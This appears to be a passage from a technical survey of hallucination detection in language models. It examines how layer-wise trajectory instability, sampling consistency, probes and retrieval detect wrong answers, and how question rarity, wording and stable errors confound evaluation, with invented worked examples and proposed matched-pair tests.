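On MATH-500, E correlates with difficulty (ρ(E,d) = 0.44) and with solution length (ρ(E,n) = 0.58), and difficulty correlates with solution length (ρ(d,n) = 0.51). Controlling for solution length cuts the correlation between E and difficulty by about half, to 0.21, even though E is an average per token. Controlling for the problem's length as well reduces it to 0.15. Differences in writing style can also hide the relationship between E and difficulty. When GPT-5.5 rewrote 150 solutions from three mathematics benchmarks under the same instruction, E's correlation with the benchmarks' order of difficulty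 rose from 0.44 to 0.75.

The effect also depends on the model. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.43 for a version of it trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.27 for a Mistral model. Three of the five models showed less revision on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. Ying and colleagues suspect that familiarity lowers revision, so a model trained heavily on competition mathematics may show little revision on such solutions even when they are hard. Their fine-tuning experiments support this. Training on solutions from only the two hardest levels reduced revision by 19.7% on the hardest problems and 17.5% on the easiest, a small difference.

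If familiarity lowers revision, predictions about well-known people and places should change less across layers than predictions about obscure ones, whether or not the answer is right. Belrose and colleagues found that answers learned late in training also tended to settle in later layers, which is consistent with this. But the evidence for rarity is less direct than the evidence for difficulty. The benchmarks here test reasoning, not recall of individual facts, and average revision in the middle layers of OLMo-2-7B rose during pretraining, so more exposure does not always mean less revision.

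### Topic, hedging and relevance

Internal scores also depend on properties of an answer that have little to do with whether it is true. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) varied these properties one at a time. They wrote questions with numerical answers, about multiplication, the years of historical events and how many times a word appears in a list. They put each question and answer into a fixed sentence template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and ran the result through Llama 3.1 8B.

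The three scores they tested describe the hidden states or attention at one layer, so they don't measure change across layers, but they are close relatives of the dispersion scores used in trajectory detectors. The hidden score is

HS = (1/m) ln det(H Hᵀ)

where the rows of H are the hidden states of the text's m tokens. It rises when the states are longer or point in more varied directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over those directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. A higher value is supposed to indicate a hallucination. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each change, with all three topics combined:

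| Change to the correct answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedging word added | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Text cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

These figures use the best layer for each entry, so they are probably slightly too high. Even so, none of the scores is good at detecting a wrong number. All three are at least as good at detecting a word such as "probably" before a correct number. The hidden score and the attention score are excellent at detecting answers that belong to another question, but on both, a self-contradictory text looks safer than a correct one.

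Combining topics hid much of the signal. For wrong numbers, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting, but only 0.57 overall. In the invented case, combining the groups raised the AUROC instead. The direction of the effect depends on whether the groups have different error rates. Yeats and colleagues created wrong answers for every topic, so the topic mostly added noise. In ordinary use, a model makes more errors on some topics than others, and the same differences between topics could make a weak detector look strong.

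Yeats and colleagues removed the topic's influence by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, computed the score f for each of these six versions, and used

f\* = (f − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the six scores. For wrong numbers of the mildest kind, with all topics combined, the AUROC rose to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy and to 0.89 for the attention score. The question is the same in all seven versions, so neither its topic nor its rarity can explain the result. The hidden states must contain information about the particular answer.

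This method needs six extra versions of the answer, and when the answer is a name, it isn't obvious which alternatives to use. When the answer is a number that is only slightly wrong, one of the alternatives may be correct. The score then partly measures whether a nearby answer is more natural for the model. This is useful, but it is different from recognising a fabricated answer by its own trajectory.

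### The same fact in different wordings

Jiang and colleagues provide the best argument against rarity as the whole explanation. They compared successful and failed prompts for the same fact, so rarity can't explain why the trajectories differ.

They also checked whether these errors were related to the subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page over a year. Among the errors they had sorted by hand, the mix of wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant replies was nearly the same in all four popularity bands. Wrong entities accounted for 28 errors both among subjects with fewer than 10,000 visits and among those with more than a million. But each band contains 50 to 52 errors in total, so these counts can't show whether errors were more common for obscure subjects.

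In a second, more relevant analysis, Jiang and colleagues took facts with four different wordings and compared the subject's popularity with the share of wordings that led to the right answer. They call the link between popularity and errors weak in the main text and not significant in the appendix. This may be because many of their questions are easy to guess. A model that has never encountered a particular French author can still infer the author's native language from the name. They also measured the popularity of the subject rather than of the fact, and a fact about a famous person can be obscure.

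The selection of facts for the comparison of trajectories may weaken the link further. The comparison includes only facts that the model got right with at least one wording, so it leaves out facts that the model never learned, which are likely to be the rarest. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also distinguishes errors that an equivalent wording corrects from errors that recur under every wording, and Jiang and colleagues' pairs contain only the correctable kind.

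Even when the fact is held fixed, the prompt's wording can be a confound. Suppose wording A fails on 10% of facts and wording B on 40%, and the failures are independent. Only B fails on 36% of facts (0.4 × 0.9), and only A fails on 6% (0.1 × 0.6). The wrong answer therefore comes from wording B in 36 of every 42 pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A detector that used only the wording would rank 86% of these pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues' prompts do differ in wording, since some end in the middle of a sentence and others ask a question and then begin the answer with "It is".

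The classifier trained on the trajectories does not benefit from the pairing either, because its random test split ignores the pairs. It would need to be tested on the same curves within each fact, using wordings absent from training. Reporting results separately for popular and obscure subjects would also show whether the classifier depends on popularity.

Sensitivity to wording is related to common detection scores. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared several scores, including perplexity and entropy, between answers that changed with the prompt and answers that did not. The scores were more closely related to whether an answer changed than to whether it was correct. A strength of Jiang and colleagues' design is that their pairs also hold this sensitivity constant, because they selected only facts that are sensitive to wording.

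### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The stricter test that Sharma and colleagues ran, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question, also holds rarity fixed. The table gives the results for HARP, which uses only the last layer, and for the multi-layer detectors ACT-ViT and LOTUS. The first figure is the ordinary AUROC and the second is the AUROC within questions:

| Model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
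|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775 / 0.678 | 0.854 / 0.785 | 0.878 / 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796 / 0.678 | 0.891 / 0.835 | 0.892 / 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TyDiQA | 0.799 / 0.827 | 0.828 / 0.819 | 0.879 / 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TyDiQA | 0.750 / 0.759 | 0.794 / 0.805 | 0.825 / 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, holding the question fixed lowers the AUROC by 6 to 12 points, so differences between questions contributed noticeably to the original scores. On TyDiQA, holding the question fixed barely changes the AUROC. Each TyDiQA question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so how often the fact appeared in training should matter less.

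All the within-question scores are well above 0.5, so these detectors don't just recognise risky questions. But this does not show that instability explains the scores, since most of LOTUS's accuracy appeared to come from features that do not depend on changes between layers. The comparison also requires at least one correct answer to each question, so, like Jiang and colleagues' pairs, it excludes questions the model failed every time, including most cases of missing knowledge.

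A within-question test, which compares answers to the same question, cannot evaluate a detector that computes its score before the answer begins, because every answer gets the same score. A fair test of such a detector has to compare different questions that are equally difficult and ask about equally rare facts.

The control also changes other measurements. On TyDiQA with Qwen2.5 7B, Sharma and colleagues found that the hidden states of wrong answers varied along more directions than those of correct ones, with an effective rank 2.0 to 2.2 times as high. When they paired each wrong answer with a correct answer to the same question, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6. About half of the apparent difference between wrong and correct answers therefore came from differences between the questions.

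*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests detectors on questions about scientists that a model can get wrong even though it can recall the relevant facts one at a time. On the questions where Llama 3.1 8B had shown that it could recall the facts, ICR Probe, which follows the residual-stream updates across layers, had an AUROC of only 0.573, compared with 0.671 for the single-layer probe SAPLMA. ICR Probe's AUROC was almost the same, at 0.569, on all the questions, including those without this check, so its poor result probably has more to do with the kind of question than with the restriction to facts the model could recall.

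Some evidence from repeated sampling, though not from layers, also suggests that the question does not fully determine whether an answer is stable. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked two models, LLaDA and Dream, each question three times and recorded whether the same wrong answer recurred. Of the 347 questions both models got wrong, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 and Dream on 84, with 67 questions in common. About 60 would be expected in common if the two models' behaviour were unrelated, so a question on which one model was consistent was only slightly more likely to make the other consistent. A fact's rarity in training data is probably similar for both models, so it can't explain much of this pattern.

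### Predicting errors and detecting fabrication

Whether the confound matters depends on what the detector is for. A system that sends risky questions to a stronger model, or looks up a source before answering, only needs to predict errors. In the invented case, checking the 450 unstable answers would catch 185 of the 300 errors, even though instability does not predict errors among the rare questions or among the common ones. Simpler methods would still be worth comparing, since checking the 500 rare questions would catch 250 errors.

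The error predictor also needs a new evaluation whenever the mix of questions changes. Suppose a company sets its threshold on general questions and then uses the detector for specialised medical questions, all about rare facts. The detector may flag most of the answers and be unable to rank them. In the invented case, it also flags 70% of the correct answers about rare facts but only 20% of those about common facts, so people with unusual questions would receive many more unjustified warnings.

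If unstable trajectories reveal fabrication, instability should separate a fabricated answer from a correct answer to a question of similar difficulty about a similarly rare fact. Otherwise, a system can't use instability to choose between two answers to the same question, or to find the false name in a paragraph about one obscure person, where every name is rare.

Rarity can also be part of a legitimate explanation for why instability accompanies false answers. A rare fact is more likely to be missing from the model, and its absence may cause both the instability and the false answer. Controlling for rarity does not remove this signal, because the model has learned some rare facts and not others. If instability reflects missing knowledge, it should be higher for facts the model has not learned than for equally rare facts that it has, whereas there should be no difference if instability reflects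 rarity alone.

### A test with matched pairs

A decisive test would use short-answer questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity, as in the dataset PopQA. The model should write its own answers, and people should check a sample of the labels. Evasive replies should be a separate category, since they are easy to recognise and are not fabrications.

Each wrong answer should then be matched with a correct one. The two questions should be about the same kind of fact, use the same wording, and have about equally popular subjects. The answers should have similar lengths and begin with tokens of similar frequency, so that the lens's bias towards some tokens can't distinguish them. Reasoning problems would be matched on the number of steps and the length of the solution instead of popularity. Matching on how often the model gets each question right over repeated attempts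 would be a mistake, because that measures the knowledge the detector should reveal.

The main result would be an AUROC restricted to the matched pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs, its standard error is about 0.016, so a true value of 0.55 would be clearly distinguishable from chance. If exact matching leaves too few pairs, one can divide the questions into narrow groups and compute

within-group AUROC = Σ w_g c_g AUROC_g / Σ w_g c_g

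where w_g and c_g are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in group g. In the invented case, this gives 0.5.

The groups must be narrow, because rarity can still vary within a broad group. Suppose the 500 rare questions consist of 250 that are 30% wrong and 60% unstable, and 250 even rarer ones that are 70% wrong and 80% unstable. The rare group is still 50% wrong and 70% unstable overall. But even if instability is unrelated to error within each half, the AUROC for the whole group is 0.54 rather than 0.5. Adjusting for popularity with a regression has a similar weakness, since page visits are only a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in training. Differences in rarity that page visits don't capture could still make instability look informative.

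One can check the matching with a question encoder like the one Seo and colleagues used. If a classifier trained on its vectors scores well above 0.5 on the matched pairs, the questions still differ in some relevant way. Both this classifier and any trained trajectory detector should learn from subjects that don't appear in the test pairs.

A second set of pairs could compare two wordings of the same fact, as Jiang and colleagues did. To remove the effect of wording, the test should include equal numbers of pairs where only wording A fails and where only wording B fails. In the earlier example, the test would keep all 6 pairs where only A fails and a random 6 of the 36 where only B fails. A detector that only recognised the wording would then score exactly 0.5.

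Finally, the researchers should repeat the comparison with pairs that also have similar output probabilities. A detector that scores 0.60 on the first set of pairs but 0.50 on these would be picking up information about individual answers, but only what the model's output already provides. If it still scored 0.60 while the question encoder stayed near 0.5, neither rarity nor output confidence would explain its score well.

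## Wrong answers with stable trajectories

Some false answers develop as steadily across the layers as true ones. In an early example from Baldock and colleagues, image networks' predictions for birds against a blue sky settled on "aeroplane" in early layers. A detector that looks for instability will miss such errors however precisely it measures it, so their share of all errors limits the proportion it can find.

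### How a wrong association leads to a smooth error

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Their account of factual recall resembles that of Yu and colleagues, with early layers gathering facts about Obama at his name and attention later carrying them to the position that predicts the answer. If "Chicago" has the strongest link to Obama in the training text, the same steps can deliver it in answer to the wrong question. (The paper also gives "studied in the city of Chicago" as a true completion, but Obama taught there and studied elsewhere.)

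A stable trajectory doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Suppose, for example, that only two tokens compete, and each of ten layers adds 0.5 to the logit of the wrong answer, "Chicago", and 0.2 to that of the correct one, "Honolulu". Chicago leads from the first of these layers, its lead grows evenly to 3, and its final probability is 0.95. If the two tokens' logits were swapped at every layer, the model would answer correctly, but every entropy and divergence would stay the same.

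Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested whether repetition in training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of people who shared several facts, continued training three models on texts about them, and varied how often one shared fact appeared with each person. As the imbalance grew, the models more strongly favoured the person who appeared more often with that fact. The measured preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in a Qwen model and from 0.01 to 0.56 in a Ministral model, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in a Llama model.

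### Errors with and without a link to the subject

Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the reference, and had another language model judge unclear cases. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the output distributions with and without the block. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise.

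Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. The cut-off is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. Some of the "unassociated" errors therefore probably depend on the name as well. The associated share of errors rises with fame, from about 1% for the people with the fewest Wikipedia visits to 29% for those with the most.

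The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama, with a separate test for each kind of error:

| Detector | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name, all layers | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Person's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

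Every probe trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of the relevant kind, so a shortage of examples can't explain the low scores on associated errors. Mistral's last-token probe showed the same gap, scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Popularity alone reaches 0.87 on unassociated errors, which makes the probes' high scores there less impressive. When the training data mixed both kinds of error, the probes' AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

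None of these detectors follows the prediction across layers, but other measurements suggest that doing so would add little. When Cheang and colleagues corrupted hidden states one layer at a time, the layers that mattered most for correct answers also mattered most for associated errors. At layer 25, the hidden states at the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated errors, compared with 0.5 among unassociated errors. The hidden states for unassociated errors are more alike because little information about the person has reached that position. Unassociated errors also have higher output entropy.

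### Errors that a model repeats

Other studies define stable errors by sampling. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's ordinary answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

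Tan and colleagues then tested four models on two question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition. Semantic entropy is at its minimum when all samples agree, so a self-consistent error can't have higher entropy than a correct answer. The results for trained probes are more informative. Single-layer probes tested on the same datasets they were trained on had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

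The probes therefore found many errors that sampling missed, and they did better than Cheang and colleagues' probes did on associated errors. Shortcuts in the questions may explain part of the difference. Trivia and science questions vary widely in topic and difficulty. Cheang and colleagues used only four kinds of question, and popularity did not separate their associated errors from correct answers. When Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

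Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers per question and counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three contained the reference answer. They call it a Ghost hallucination if at least two of the answers agree, and a Flickering one if all three differ. For example, LLaDA gave baseball as Masahito Noto's sport all three times, although he plays football. But when asked who composed "The Mission", it gave a different wrong answer each time.

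For each detection score, they subtracted the AUROC on Ghosts from the AUROC on Flickering hallucinations. The table gives the range of this gap over three datasets:

| Model | Ghost share of hallucinations | Gap, disagreement | Gap, wording | Gap, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 0.40–0.46 | 0.13–0.22 | 0.08–0.17 |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 0.35–0.46 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.12–0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 0.37–0.43 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.14–0.26 |
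| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 0.36–0.43 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.09–0.18 |

Darshan and colleagues point out that the first gap is circular, because disagreement between answers also defines the two groups. The other two columns measure how much the full responses differ in wording and meaning. The gap is smaller there but stays positive in all 12 cases. The Ghost shares are less reliable. LLaDA's share on one dataset fell from 65% to 20% under a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing. A repeated refusal can also count as a Ghost, as when Llama answered three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion.

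One of the paper's experiments uses trajectories across denoising steps instead of layers. It tested LLaDA and Dream, diffusion language models that start from a masked answer and fill it in over 128 steps. From a single sample, a classifier used the step at which each answer token became fixed and the model's confidence before and at that step. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.79 on Ghosts and 0.64 to 0.89 on Flickering hallucinations. A repeated error can therefore leave some trace in the process that produced it. But each denoising step is a full pass through the network, so this result supports layer-based detection only by analogy.

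A model can give the same answer repeatedly even when its trajectory across layers is unstable. In the late-change case from the first section, the model would produce A in 90% of samples, even though B led until the last layer. If some self-consistent errors form this way, a trajectory detector could catch errors that sampling misses. One could test this by measuring late divergence on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors and on equally consistent correct answers.

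### How stable errors affect recall and false alarms

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. An invented detector flags 80% of the errors with unstable trajectories, 10% of the errors with stable ones, and 10% of the correct answers:

| Stable share of errors | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct flagged | Correct passed | Recall | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
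| 0% | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 80% | 33% |
| 20% | 132 | 68 | 80 | 720 | 66% | 38% |
| 50% | 90 | 110 | 80 | 720 | 45% | 47% |
| 80% | 48 | 152 | 80 | 720 | 24% | 63% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common they are, so it falls from 0.85 in the first row to 0.57 in the last. A lower threshold wouldn't help with the stable errors, because the detector can't distinguish them from correct answers. To catch half of them, it would also have to flag half of the correct answers.

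The detector can look worse when the model is better. If a larger model avoided three-quarters of the 160 unstable errors in the second row but none of the 40 stable ones, roughly the pattern Tan and colleagues found, it would make only 80 errors. The detector would catch 36 of them and flag 92 correct answers, so 72% of its flags would be false alarms.

The choice of labels has a similar effect. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* argues that replies such as "I am not sure but maybe" should not count as hallucinations, because they warn the user. Excluding them would probably raise the share of stable errors in a test and lower the scores of instability-based detectors.

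### Competing associations in the prompt

A model can also give a wrong answer despite having learned the relevant fact, because another part of the prompt is more strongly associated with that answer. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the options are Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, and the prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, yet the model answers with his name, possibly because it links him more strongly with the record label.

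Their detector looks for such misleading keywords by neutralising each keyword in turn and measuring how much this changes the model's preference between its answer and an alternative. It then removes the most influential keyword and repeats the procedure. If a misleading keyword caused a wrong answer, removing it should make the model prefer the correct one. If the answer was correct, removing the keyword that supported it should leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier combines these changes in preference with hidden states from two layers.

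Tong and colleagues also sorted errors into four regimes. They tested whether the model knew the required fact or could do the required calculation, and sampled six more answers to the original prompt. The table gives each regime's share of the errors, with ScientistQA restricted to questions whose facts the model knew according to an earlier test:

| Regime | Sign | Recommended detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
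|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Firm preference for a wrong answer in the knowledge test | External evidence | 0% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Knowledge deficit | No firm preference in the knowledge test | Sampling or hidden states | 15% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Context distraction | Passes the test, but at least 5 of 6 samples are wrong | Keyword perturbation | 57% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | Passes the test, and 2 to 4 of 6 samples are wrong | Sampling or hidden states | 26% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

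Wrong knowledge and context distraction are the regimes most likely to produce stable errors, and together they make up more than half of the errors on each dataset. The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3.1 8B. SelfCheckGPT measures contradictions between sampled answers, and MiniCheck compares how well a reference text supports each of the two candidate answers.

| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
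|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| ICR Probe, all layers | 0.573 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.837 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

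ICR Probe, the only detector here that follows updates across layers, scores lower than SAPLMA on all four datasets.

The results only partly fit the recommendations. Perturbation does well on ScientistQA and DROP, where context distraction is the most common regime. But it also does best on TriviaQA, where nearly half of the errors come from wrong knowledge and external evidence should work better. On GSM8K, context distraction is again the most common regime, yet the middle-layer probe and SelfCheckGPT both beat perturbation. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics often build up over many steps instead of depending on one keyword. They don't report each detector's AUROC within each regime, which would test the recommendations more directly.

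Perturbation may also contribute less than the table suggests. On ScientistQA, the model's original preference between the two candidate answers scored only 0.653, while a classifier that used Llama's hidden states for both answers, without perturbation, scored 0.894. Adding the perturbation features raised this to 0.910, although they helped more on new subject areas. A trained detector can therefore find many persistent errors if it can compare the answer with a plausible alternative, but in ordinary use someone first has to supply that alternative. Yeats and colleagues' scores similarly improved when they compared a number with altered versions of itself.

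### Correct answers with unstable trajectories

Instability-based detectors also raise false alarms when a correct answer requires computation in late layers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, treat late settling as a good sign in models that reason in writing. They decode every layer with the output matrix and find the first layer whose prediction diverges from the final one by at most 0.5. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the layers, they call the token a deep-thinking token. Only a large late change meets this criterion. In the invented late-change case, the divergence never exceeds 0.25, so that token would count as settled at layer 1.

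In one answer from the 36-layer model GPT-OSS-120B, predictions for words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while predictions for the final answer and the tokens after "+" and "=" settled in late layers. The prediction for the answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it. A detector that treats late settling as a warning sign would therefore tend to flag the result of each calculation when it first appears.

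Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on four mathematics and science benchmarks. They sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and correlated this share with accuracy across the groups. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 pairings of model and benchmark and averaged 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best measure of output confidence. These figures don't show how well the share predicts whether a single response is correct. If the five groups had accuracies of 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, the correlation could still be 1. Response length may also contribute to the correlation, since shorter responses tended to be more accurate (average correlation 0.59).

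Late settling can thus accompany better answers in reasoning models, even if it accompanies errors on some factual questions. A detector trained on trivia to treat late settling as a sign of error could flag the more reliable solutions to a mathematics problem.

### Combining trajectories with other signals

A second detector helps most if it finds errors that the first one misses. For the row of the confusion table where half of the errors are stable, we can combine the trajectory detector with a sampling method whose mistakes are independent of the detector's within each group, and flag an answer if either method does. If the sampling method has the same detection rates as the trajectory detector, the combination catches 96 of the 100 unstable errors but only 19 of the 100 stable ones. If it instead catches 60% of both kinds of error and still flags 10% of correct answers, the combination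 catches 92 unstable and 64 stable errors. Both combinations flag 152 correct answers.

Tong and colleagues found that sampling (SelfCheckGPT) and keyword perturbation complement each other on GSM8K. With Llama, SelfCheckGPT alone had an AUROC of 0.783 and perturbation alone 0.732, and the two combined reached 0.821. Combining perturbation with the middle-layer probe raised the better individual score by only 0.004 to 0.014, depending on the model. On ScientistQA, adding SelfCheckGPT to perturbation did not improve the results. None of these combinations included a score for change across layers.

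Chen and colleagues combined layer trajectories with sampling, but to choose answers rather than flag errors. Their method stops unpromising responses early and takes a vote among those with a high share of deep-thinking tokens. It performed as well as or better than an ordinary vote with about half the computation. But if most samples repeat the same false answer, the vote will probably still choose it.

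A second model can supply information that the first one lacks. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model process each answer and trained a probe on its hidden states too. For self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the original probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 70B scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. Most of this gain came from using Llama's hidden states in place of Qwen's. Two verifiers with only 3 billion parameters gave better evidence that the models supply different information. Neither verifier's probe exceeded 0.825 alone, but combining them with the original probe raised the scores to 0.836 and 0.845.

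Small perturbations may also expose wrong answers with stable trajectories. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Majeed (2026) proposes that a slight perturbation sharply raises the gradient when a confident answer is false but changes it little when the answer reflects stable knowledge. Majeed reports that this measure, which uses a response that the unperturbed trajectory may not show, detects confident errors better than methods that use entropy or hidden states.

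Retrieval can catch a stable error because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Given full profiles of the scientists, MiniCheck reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the complete ScientistQA dataset, compared with 0.794 for perturbation. MiniCheck was close to chance on GSM8K and DROP, where the answer often requires a calculation.

Retrieval takes more resources than reading hidden states, so a system might look up sources only for the answers that a trajectory detector flags. In the row where half of the errors are stable, this would mean 170 lookups instead of 1,000, but perfect retrieval could then correct at most 90 of the 200 errors, because the detector would not flag the other 110. The system could estimate how many errors the detector misses by also looking up a random sample of the unflagged answers.
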